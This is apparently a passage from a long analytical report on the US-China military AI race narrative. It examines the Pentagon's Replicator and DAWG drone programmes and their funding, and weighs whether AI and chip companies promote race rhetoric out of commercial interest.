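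The claim also depends on how restrained American forces are. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. Späth argues that targeting is now too fast for people to review each strike meaningfully. If so, formal American rules may matter less in battle than their supporters and critics assume.

### Which claims does the record support?

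Public evidence points fairly strongly to an American lead in military AI systems that forces have used, although secret Chinese programmes or rapid progress since 2024 could have narrowed it. It does not support the claim that the PLA leads in military AI. The evidence is much stronger for a more modest warning, that the PLA is trying AI in almost every part of its work and could catch up in some areas within a few years.

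The claim about companies is partly right. Private firms supply the PLA with a wide range of AI, but nobody has shown that the PLA adopts the technology faster than the Pentagon, and the contracts suggest that firms work with it more because of incentives than compulsion. The evidence strongly supports the claim about restraint when it concerns surveillance, propaganda and the lack of independent oversight, but only weakly supports it for weapons, because the little that is public shows the PLA testing its systems and mostly keeping people in charge of them.

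## Which Pentagon programmes were justified by China, and what did they deliver?

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised that the Pentagon's new Replicator initiative would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other machines within two years to counter China. The last public count, from the summer of 2025, was in the hundreds. The office that took over the work has since asked Congress for $54.6 billion, much more than Replicator's budget, and officials defended the request mainly by citing lessons from Ukraine.

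### An argument about numbers

In her launch speech, which Breaking Defense reported, Hicks said Replicator responded to China's biggest military advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people." She did not argue that China was ahead in AI. She said America would counter China's mass with platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Pentagon calls such systems "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing them.

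The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the reasoning. A force made up of many cheap machines loses little when the enemy destroys one, and it gives the enemy more targets to find. An enemy that fires an expensive interceptor at each machine also spends more than the machine cost. AI is meant to let a few people control many machines, and eventually to let the machines coordinate with one another.

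This premise was much easier to check than a claim about Chinese AI, and even critics of the China warnings accept that China has more warships. Congress did not dispute it either. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House Armed Services Committee hearing on Replicator that October, called "sheer mass" the Chinese Communist Party's greatest asymmetric advantage and doubted only whether the plan would work.

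According to the Congressional Research Service, officials also drew on the war in Ukraine, whose forces were using perhaps 10,000 cheap systems a month against a larger army. Ukraine's experience was evidence that cheap drones might help to counter China.

Officials also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. *Move Fast and Scale*, a history that Hicks published in June 2026 with her former speechwriter, Sherman, says the PLA's rapid progress created the urgency behind Replicator. But it also says the plan began as a reform. In June 2023 an adviser urged Hicks to pick one ambitious project that would force the bureaucracy to work faster, and first presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse". Hicks chose drones afterwards. She also hoped to revive an American drone industry that the Chinese company DJI had largely crowded out.

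Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead American forces in a war over Taiwan, had already put such systems at the top of the list it wanted the Pentagon to speed up, so China was probably more than a pretext for reform. Hicks seems to have wanted both to counter China and to reform procurement, and to have known that the threat from China would win more support than a complaint about procurement. William Hartung, a longtime critic of military spending, also saw a commercial motive. His *Will the Pentagon's Techno-Fantasies Pave the Way for War with China?* points out that Hicks announced Replicator at a conference of the arms industry's biggest trade group.

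### Thousands promised, hundreds confirmed

According to Air University, Hicks said in August 2024 that Replicator was still on track for "multiple thousands in multiple domains" by the end of August 2025. She put the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

Finding even that much money was awkward because Hicks launched the initiative between budgets. The Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move $300 million from other programmes, and Congress provided a little over $200 million for 2024. The Congressional Research Service presents these as separate sums. Hicks and Sherman explain that the lawmakers who set annual spending took money from the accounts the Pentagon had offered and put it into the 2024 budget, so adding the two figures would probably count some of it twice. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025, but Congress passed no regular defence budget that year.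 In July 2025 it provided $500 million for similar systems through reconciliation, a procedure for passing money outside the annual defence appropriation.

Replicator's first systems reached troops in May 2024. They included the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. The best public account of the results comes from T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator's first phase and spoke at the Brookings Institution panel *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) on August 21, 2025. Aviation Today (2025) quotes him as saying that his unit had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left and had "thousands more on contract". He called this "sort of, mission accomplished".

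Others have since repeated the lower number as the final result. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline, citing one former official, evidently Allen. Responsible Statecraft, published by the Quincy Institute, then cited the briefing to counter officials who had praised the programme. Neither is an independent count. Allen had left about two months before the deadline, and the exact number is classified, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Hicks and Sherman write that they do not know whether the Pentagon met the target.

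Replicator probably did not field multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025. Allen's unit had delivered fewer than 1,000 in the roughly thirteen months to June 2025. To reach even 2,000 by the end of August, the Pentagon would have had to deliver more in under three months than it had in those thirteen. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that June that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands, not that it had fielded them.

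Officials kept most details secret because they believed the PLA would try to steal them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means they used the threat from China to justify both the programme and the lack of a public record of its results. Some members of Congress complained that they could not get enough information either.

### Why it fell short

Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst who testified at the 2023 hearing, had predicted the delay. He warned that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's deadlines except in very limited circumstances.

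Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a 2026 commentary, blames the machines as well as the process. Some had technical faults or worked badly with existing command systems, others were unfinished, and the chosen drones cost too much to build in large numbers. It also says the Pentagon failed to buy software that could command a large mixed swarm. The Pentagon did hire seven companies to work on autonomy and control, so the complaint must be that their work was inadequate or late.

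Hicks and Sherman put more weight on Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late. They also point out that more than 30 companies had won contracts by November 2024, three-quarters of them not traditional defence contractors. The Washington Times reported that Replicator's supporters similarly say its more important mission was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. It may have done so, but that is much harder to measure than whether it delivered the number of systems Hicks had promised Congress by the date she gave.

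### From Replicator to DAWG

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drone work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new office under Special Operations Command. According to a commentary in Defense One, the Pentagon dissolved Replicator, but Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive". Both may be right, since the name and management changed but the purchases continued.

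Replicator's second phase, which aimed to shoot down small drones, went to a separate task force. China had been a minor reason for that phase. According to Hicks and Sherman, Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, chose it because Iran and its allies were attacking American forces with drones, and because unidentified drones had been flying over bases in the United States.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a broader AI strategy, in which he judged delay to be riskier than imperfection. He called for an "AI-first" force and set out seven projects, including GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, and Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies would try out new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth described military AI as a race and wanted the armed forces to build on their lead over America's adversaries. Nicolas Chaillan had demanded similar haste in 2021 because he believed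 China was ahead. If leading and trailing are both reasons to speed up, evidence about who is ahead can hardly change the policy.

### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026. The Cipher Brief noted that this exceeded the $52.8 billion request for the whole Marine Corps. The NSCAI had wanted at least $8 billion a year for military AI research.

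The 240-fold increase exaggerates the change, because DAWG was new in 2026 and other offices held most of the money for drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* gives figures for a fairer comparison. The Pentagon requested $16.5 billion for autonomous and counter-drone systems in 2026. For 2027, it requested $74.6 billion, about four and a half times as much, in a slightly broader category.

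Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, justified the request by saying "drone warfare is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with him, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale". None of the remarks DefenseScoop quoted from the briefing concerned China. American forces had gone to war with Iran two months earlier, so officials could cite recent fighting rather than a possible war over Taiwan.

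The details of the plan suggest that China still mattered. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, divides $53.6 billion of the request as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems;
- $14.4 billion for defences against them;
- $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", or supplying forces under attack;
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets machines work together;
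- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel.

The logistics money is the most clearly tied to the Pacific, where supplies would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean. Collaborative autonomy, the item closest to AI, makes up only about 8 per cent of the $54.6 billion total. Most of the total is therefore not AI spending, and some of it is not specific to China.

Some of the new drone units have nothing to do with China. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command in 2026 to work against drug cartels and respond to disasters, MeriTalk reported. The command plans to coordinate with DAWG.

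### A bet on reconciliation

Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress had yet to pass. Hurst said the Pentagon chose reconciliation because it would have longer to spend the money, it wanted a one-time increase, and drone technology was changing quickly.

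Defense One's commentary defends the arrangement on practical grounds. DAWG did not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to spend $54.6 billion in a year. With up to five years to spend it, DAWG could wait for better technology rather than rush to buy drones that would soon be obsolete. But the Pentagon had used the speed of China's build-up to justify haste, so funding an urgent need through the least certain part of the budget would be odd.

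Lawmakers were more supportive of the programme than of its funding method. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes policy but does not provide money, proposed letting the Pentagon create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found broad support for new technology in both chambers' defence policy bills, but also frustration that the Pentagon had not used the flexibility it already had.

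The Senate's appropriators were more sceptical. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that they were already casting doubt on another defence reconciliation bill that June. They set out their objections in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which accompanied their draft bill in November. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from it. The senators argued that companies would not build factories on the strength of a single payment, and that progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

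They did not dispute the threat from China, which they named first among four "increasingly aligned adversaries", with Russia, Iran and North Korea. They recommended almost $92 billion more than the administration's annual request for a group of priorities that included drones and counter-drone technology. Their summary does not give the amount for drones, so it does not show how much of DAWG's request they would replace.

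Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already asked how many "exquisite weapons" the Pentagon would give up for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Hicks had avoided that choice by promising that Replicator would supplement expensive weapons, not replace them. If officials believe that large numbers of cheap weapons are the best answer to China, they should be willing to cut something else to pay for them.

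### Did Hegseth ask for another $50 billion?

On September 30, 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would rank alongside the commands that run American operations worldwide. It was meant to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). It is due to open late in 2027. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that its start-up money also depended on the doubtful reconciliation bill.

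Two weeks later Hegseth told an Army conference that the Pentagon needed roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. He was very probably repeating the request for $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget in round numbers, though he did not say so. Breaking Defense had reported in April that the $53.6 billion was also reconciliation money, and Hegseth called his figure a one-time investment, as Hurst had described the earlier one in similar terms. Oliverio treats the two figures as separate, which would bring the total above $100 billion.

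Several other totals for 2027 overlap as well, including one for AI and command networks in a DefenseScoop report.

| Figure | What it covers | Relation to the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | DAWG | $1 billion from the regular budget and $53.6 billion from reconciliation |
| $74.6 billion | Drones, counter-drone systems and some related weapons | The $53.6 billion plus $21 billion |
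| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command networks | Includes about $54 billion for autonomy |
| About $50 billion | Hegseth's call in October | Probably the $53.6 billion, rounded |

The third row implies that all the other AI and command networks in that total would get only about $4.5 billion.

Hegseth said the money would buy hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones, and eventually millions. The Army expects to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Replicator had about the same budget for a few thousand systems, which would have cost $200,000 each even if it had delivered 5,000. The Army can promise so many more because it is buying much simpler machines, mostly for infantry units. Few drones at that price could fly far enough to reach a Chinese fleet from an American base.

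### Would cheap drones help defend Taiwan?

Supporters of cheap drones argue that China would have to send ships across about 100 miles of water to take Taiwan, and that the defenders would only have to stop enough of those ships for the invasion to fail. This argument holds whichever country leads in AI. Hicks said in September 2023 that cheap autonomous systems "can help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor", according to the Department of Defense.

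If a $100,000 drone forces a Chinese warship to fire a $1 million missile, the side that launched it loses $900,000 less than China, even if the missile destroys the drone. If the ship carries 50 such missiles, it has only guns and jamming to stop the fifty-first drone. The drones do not need better AI than China's to have this effect, as long as they can find a ship and keep flying when they lose contact with their operators.

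The Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have the range for the Pacific or can cope with its weather. Taiwan could store shorter-range drones on the island before a war, but it would be hard to send many more once China had surrounded it. At the 2023 hearing, Gallagher also warned the Pentagon not to pay for Replicator by buying fewer long-range anti-ship missiles, which can already sink Chinese ships from a distance. Hicks assured him that it would not. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into the programme in July 2024.

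China has a large drone industry, so the PLA could also send cheap drones to use up American and Taiwanese missiles. In that contest, price and monthly output may matter more than the quality of the drones' AI, and China probably has the advantage in both price and output.

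## Does the race narrative serve the companies that promote it?

American AI companies that disagree about policy mostly agree that the United States is in a race with China, and each tends to ask for whatever would help its own business. Scale AI and Palantir wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. OpenAI wanted data centres and looser copyright rules, Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, and Nvidia wanted looser ones. The race narrative, which treats American and Chinese AI development as a single contest that one side will win, has helped most of these companies, though it has also cost the chipmakers a great deal of money. A company's leaders can believe the narrative even if the company gains from it.

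### Scale AI, Palantir and Anduril

In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", with a code linking to a letter that set out a five-point plan. Yi-Ling Liu, who describes the advertisement in *Transformer*, notes that Scale AI had secured a Pentagon deal worth up to $249 million. The company secured that deal in 2022, before both the advertisement and Wang's 2023 testimony on Chinese spending, so neither can have led to it. By the time the advertisement ran, Trump had already picked Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, as his science adviser.

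Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the department's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT happened in the same years, and either could have persuaded officials to spend more. Yi-Ling Liu also reports that Palantir has contracts worth up to $10 billion. That figure matches the ten-year ceiling of an August 2025 Army agreement that merged dozens of existing contracts, so the new business is probably much smaller.

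Anduril makes drones and the software that coordinates them. The Pentagon chose some of Anduril's drones for its Replicator programme in November 2024. A month later Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI on defences against drones, and said the AI race with China made this a pivotal moment. It had an obvious interest in saying so, though the case for using cheap drones to defend Taiwan does not depend on who is winning that race.

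### OpenAI's appeals in 2017 and 2025

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *The New Yorker*. People close to Altman had privately questioned whether they could trust him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* recounts one episode from it: starting in 2017, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Altman said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things."

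*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the project up, but the official's words don't establish that, since Altman could have based the pitch on a rumour he believed. China had published an ambitious industrial plan for AI that July, and someone might have turned it into a secret crash programme in the retelling. Still, anyone who cites a specific foreign project when asking for billions ought to be able to say how they know about it.

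That year OpenAI's leaders also discussed what staff called the "countries plan". Greg Brockman, a co-founder, considered playing world powers against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side protects itself and all end up worse off. He said every nation would have to fund OpenAI, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". The company dropped the plan some months later, after employees threatened to quit. These accounts depend partly on unnamed sources and on memories almost nine years old, but they are rare evidence that people inside an AI company discussed using rivalry between states to raise money.

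The 2017 pitch apparently failed, and OpenAI raised billions privately instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft. By December 2024, Altman was backing Trump as the president who could help America beat China (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*). He also gave $1 million to the inauguration fund.

In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Yi-Ling Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in it and finds that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, put more AI into government and relax copyright limits on training data. The copyright request has the weakest connection to the threat. Chinese developers may well train on copyrighted books without permission, but American companies could also keep pace by paying for licences, which would cost them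 money but might not slow them down.

The White House plan published that July describes the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. It promises faster permits for data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon, but doesn't address copyright. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, but the administration already wanted most of it. Trump had revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, weeks before OpenAI made its requests.

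In 2025 the Pentagon also gave awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites these awards as a sign of official interest in buying military AI. The equal ceilings suggest that warnings about China did not win the awards, because if they had, the companies that warned most loudly should have done better than the others.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chip exports

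Anthropic and Nvidia both argue from the US rivalry with China but recommend opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" in which democracies would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. Other countries could then move towards democracy and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with superior AI-equipped forces. The argument for chip controls is that training and running the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which American companies design and China cannot yet make in quantity.

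Any influence Anthropic had on US controls on chip exports to China did not last. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to keep the controls strict. A month later the government banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In May it withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era measure meant to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted chips through other countries. By 2026 it was allowing some sales to China of Nvidia's more powerful H200.

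Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". It argues that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will learn to do without them, and that Chinese suppliers will then grow strong enough to compete abroad. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory similarly, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. Phenomenal World (October 2025) gave a commercial explanation for the shift toward exports, arguing that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn behind the controls and were looking for customers overseas.

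The two companies also argued about facts. In May 2025, after Anthropic described how smugglers were getting chips into China, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Later developments favoured Anthropic, at least on the scale of the smuggling. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, told a congressional hearing that the Justice Department had just announced a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case.

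The best figures on Chinese production also support the advocates of controls. Writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith cites estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the US figure of about 6.89 million. Feith wants tight controls, but he also says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of a shortage. Nvidia's prediction that controls will eventually create a strong Chinese rival could still come true, since low output in 2026 does not show how much Huawei will make in 2032.

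Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, estimates in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that export controls have cost Nvidia, AMD, Intel, ASML, Samsung and other firms in the supply chain hundreds of billions of dollars. He also argues that the controls provoke retaliation, such as Chinese limits on rare earth exports, and block cooperation on safety. He describes the companies building China's best models as civilian, with little or no link to the military. He was too confident about this, because PLA units were asking suppliers to install DeepSeek's models by the end of 2024.

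Triolo gives a figure for Nvidia's lost business, but the company has done well anyway. Its quarterly revenue rose 103 per cent in the year to late 2026, according to Tao and Chi (2026) in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Nvidia could sell nearly every chip it made, so it may have sold the chips it could not sell in China to customers elsewhere. But it has had more to lose from the race narrative than any other firm discussed here, since the narrative is the main justification for restricting its exports.

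*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning in November 2026 amid allegations of several affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese agent. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) describes the Commerce Department then completing a new rule on AI exports. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a new board committee on export controls, to which the existing trade compliance team will report. Such allegations would make Nvidia a less effective advocate, but they have no bearing on whether selling chips to China would strengthen or weaken America's position.

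### Aschenbrenner's essay and the call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most influential version of the AGI race argument. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". According to Transformer, he wanted America to build computing centres and power plants on a trillion-dollar scale to stay ahead. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

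The fund is better evidence that he believed his forecast about AI than that he believed his forecast about China. An investor who expects companies to spend a trillion dollars on computing will buy chip and power stocks whether or not China is racing. He published the essay before he had a fund to promote, though he may already have been planning one. Any government programme of the kind he proposed would now raise the value of the fund's holdings.

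In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, made a similar proposal. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wider audience. The timing suggests that the essay helped, but doesn't prove that the commissioners took the idea from it. One of them, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became a senior official at the State Department.

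A programme like the Manhattan Project would bring contracts to chipmakers and data centre builders. But the Army ran the original in secret, and in a repeat of it, frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, might lose control of their own research. The original project also began from fear of a German bomb, but Allied investigators found before the German surrender that Germany was not close to building one.

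### What *When the Chips Are Down* found

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest study of the companies' role. It traces the race narrative from 2017 through three administrations and compares what technology leaders said about China with the policies they wanted and the people they had in government. Liu's article draws on this study.

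Rendall and colleagues found that the companies had used the China argument almost from the start. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, while courting the Chinese government, he had jogged across Tiananmen Square for the cameras. They quote him in August 2026 still calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His warnings began after his hopes of bringing Facebook to China had faded. That timing is consistent with self-interest, but years of failed negotiations with Beijing could also have changed his mind about China.

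Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also found that the same story supported opposite policies under Biden and Trump, who had different networks around them. Several Biden officials who designed the chip controls had worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that produced the best estimates of PLA spending. CSET and the research organisation RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Trump's advisers came from investment firms and companies such as Scale AI, and cared more about selling American technology widely. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Qualcomm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Yi-Ling Liu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

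Their third finding is that China shows little sign of a serious national AGI project. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does, but only as something to "explore". The state has not gathered the country's scarce computing power into one place, as such a project would probably require. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI but have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise describes the AGI race as a powerful but misleading story. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, saying that the only real AGI race is among companies based mostly in America.

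This is good evidence against Altman's 2017 claim and the strongest form of the race narrative, in which both governments are racing to build AGI. It is weaker evidence against more modest versions. A government that plans to put ordinary AI into factories and military units can still become a dangerous rival, and Beijing could hide an AGI programme or start one later.

The study's approach can show who gained and who had access to officials, but not what those officials would have done without the companies. A related project on how AI companies capture regulation, including through the stories they tell, had the same limit. One of its researchers said in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they could not draw a causal link between the companies' efforts and citizens' loss of influence.

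### The case against the companies

William Hartung, who saw a commercial motive in the launch of Replicator, has long argued that contractors and their investors promote threats that sell weapons. In a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, made a broader case, describing a new military economy in which big technology firms, start-ups and venture capitalists push the Pentagon towards AI. By his count, the largest military and intelligence contracts that big technology firms won between 2018 and 2022 had a combined potential value of at least $53 billion. Like Palantir's $10 billion, that total is the most the government could spend under the contracts, and much of it is for ordinary cloud computing that the government would need even if China had no AI.

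Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the race talk "simply a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding" in the institute's *Big tech enters the war business*. She argues that companies use it to present any demand for accountability as a threat to the nation, and to make themselves seem too strategically important to fail. The dispute over the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is a partial counterexample. Anthropic had been among the companies warning most loudly about China, but when it refused to support autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Sam Altman quickly agreed a deal for OpenAI to replace it, as The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as replaceable, though it still depended on the industry as a whole.

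The AI Now Institute's better argument is that governments which promote national monopolies do not necessarily end up with competitive industries. If so, favouring a few large companies might be the wrong way to beat China, even if the race is entirely real.

Some critics point to the companies' interests and also accuse them of dishonesty. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls the rhetoric disingenuous. Supporting that charge takes more than a list of contracts, because it is a claim about what people privately think.

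### Does an interest show insincerity?

A company's stake makes its warning less informative, but it does not make the warning false. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that China is racing for AGI and that it is not. A company that would warn of a race 90 per cent of the time if there were one, and 80 per cent of the time if there were not, should barely move the listener:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

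A speaker with nothing to gain might warn 90 per cent of the time if the race were real and only 20 per cent if it were not. That warning should raise a listener's estimate that the race is real from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent. The warning from the speaker who stands to gain provides almost no evidence, but it does not lower the estimate below 50 per cent. It would have to do so if self-interest were a reason to believe the opposite.

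The companies' disagreements reveal how each of them argues. Their accounts of where China stands differ along with their remedies.

| Who | Where China stands | Remedy | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Palantir | Investing heavily to win | A bigger Pentagon AI budget | Sales to the Pentagon |
| OpenAI | Able to prevail unless America builds faster | Data centres, government adoption, looser copyright | Cheaper growth and a large customer |
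| Anthropic | Behind, mainly for lack of chips | Tighter export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Close behind, and able to build its own chips | Looser export controls | Chip sales in China |

Every company's remedy suits its business. That supports the critics, but the people promoting these remedies may be lying, or they may sincerely believe what they say. People who think chips should spread around the world are more likely to work at Nvidia, and people who fear what a dictatorship would do with powerful AI are more likely to join Anthropic. Once there, they hear their employer's arguments every day.

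Anthropic and Nvidia have opposed interests, yet both treat Chinese developers as serious competitors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each company gains from making the claim. Anthropic's argument depends on China being dangerous, and Nvidia's depends on China being able to manage without American chips.

People with no product to sell give the same warnings. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in AI and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman, who testified at the same hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Policy experts also disagree for reasons that have little to do with selling chips. Hudson argues for tight controls, while R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that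 poorly explained controls have driven other countries to look for alternatives to American suppliers, which helps China.

These voices are not fully independent of the industry. Palantir's Shyam Sankar appears as a trustee in Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge*. Politicians have their own stakes, since few voters punish them for being tough on China, and many of them learned about AI from the executives who testify before them. When asked in June 2026 whether people use the race as an instrument, R. David Edelman, who directs a technology and national security project at MIT, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* that he thought some people on both sides truly see a race. But he did not think it drove most American policy, and he said Americans give it too much weight because it is simple.

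The critics have funders and motives too. *Transformer*, which published Yi-Ling Liu's article, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. The article discloses this and lists the foundation among those that shaped Biden's policy. Liu deserves some extra trust for criticising the publication's main funder. Triolo advises companies, some of which may want fewer controls. Hartung has worked for the pro-restraint Quincy Institute.

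Beijing also benefits from the charge of threat inflation. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold a *Wired* investigation into a group that spread pro-AI messages and fear of China, and presented it as proof that America exaggerates the threat. An American reporter did the investigation, and a party newspaper's use of it does not make it less accurate.

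### What would separate belief from salesmanship?

Private records are the best evidence of what people believe, because people have less reason to put on a show in them. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials always came back to China in background conversations, and were blunter about beating it than in public. This suggests the officials believed what they said. For the companies, the nearest equivalent is the account of OpenAI's countries plan, which suggests the opposite. Internal emails about the advertisements and submissions of 2025 would be more useful, particularly any in which executives discussed how strong they thought Chinese developers were.

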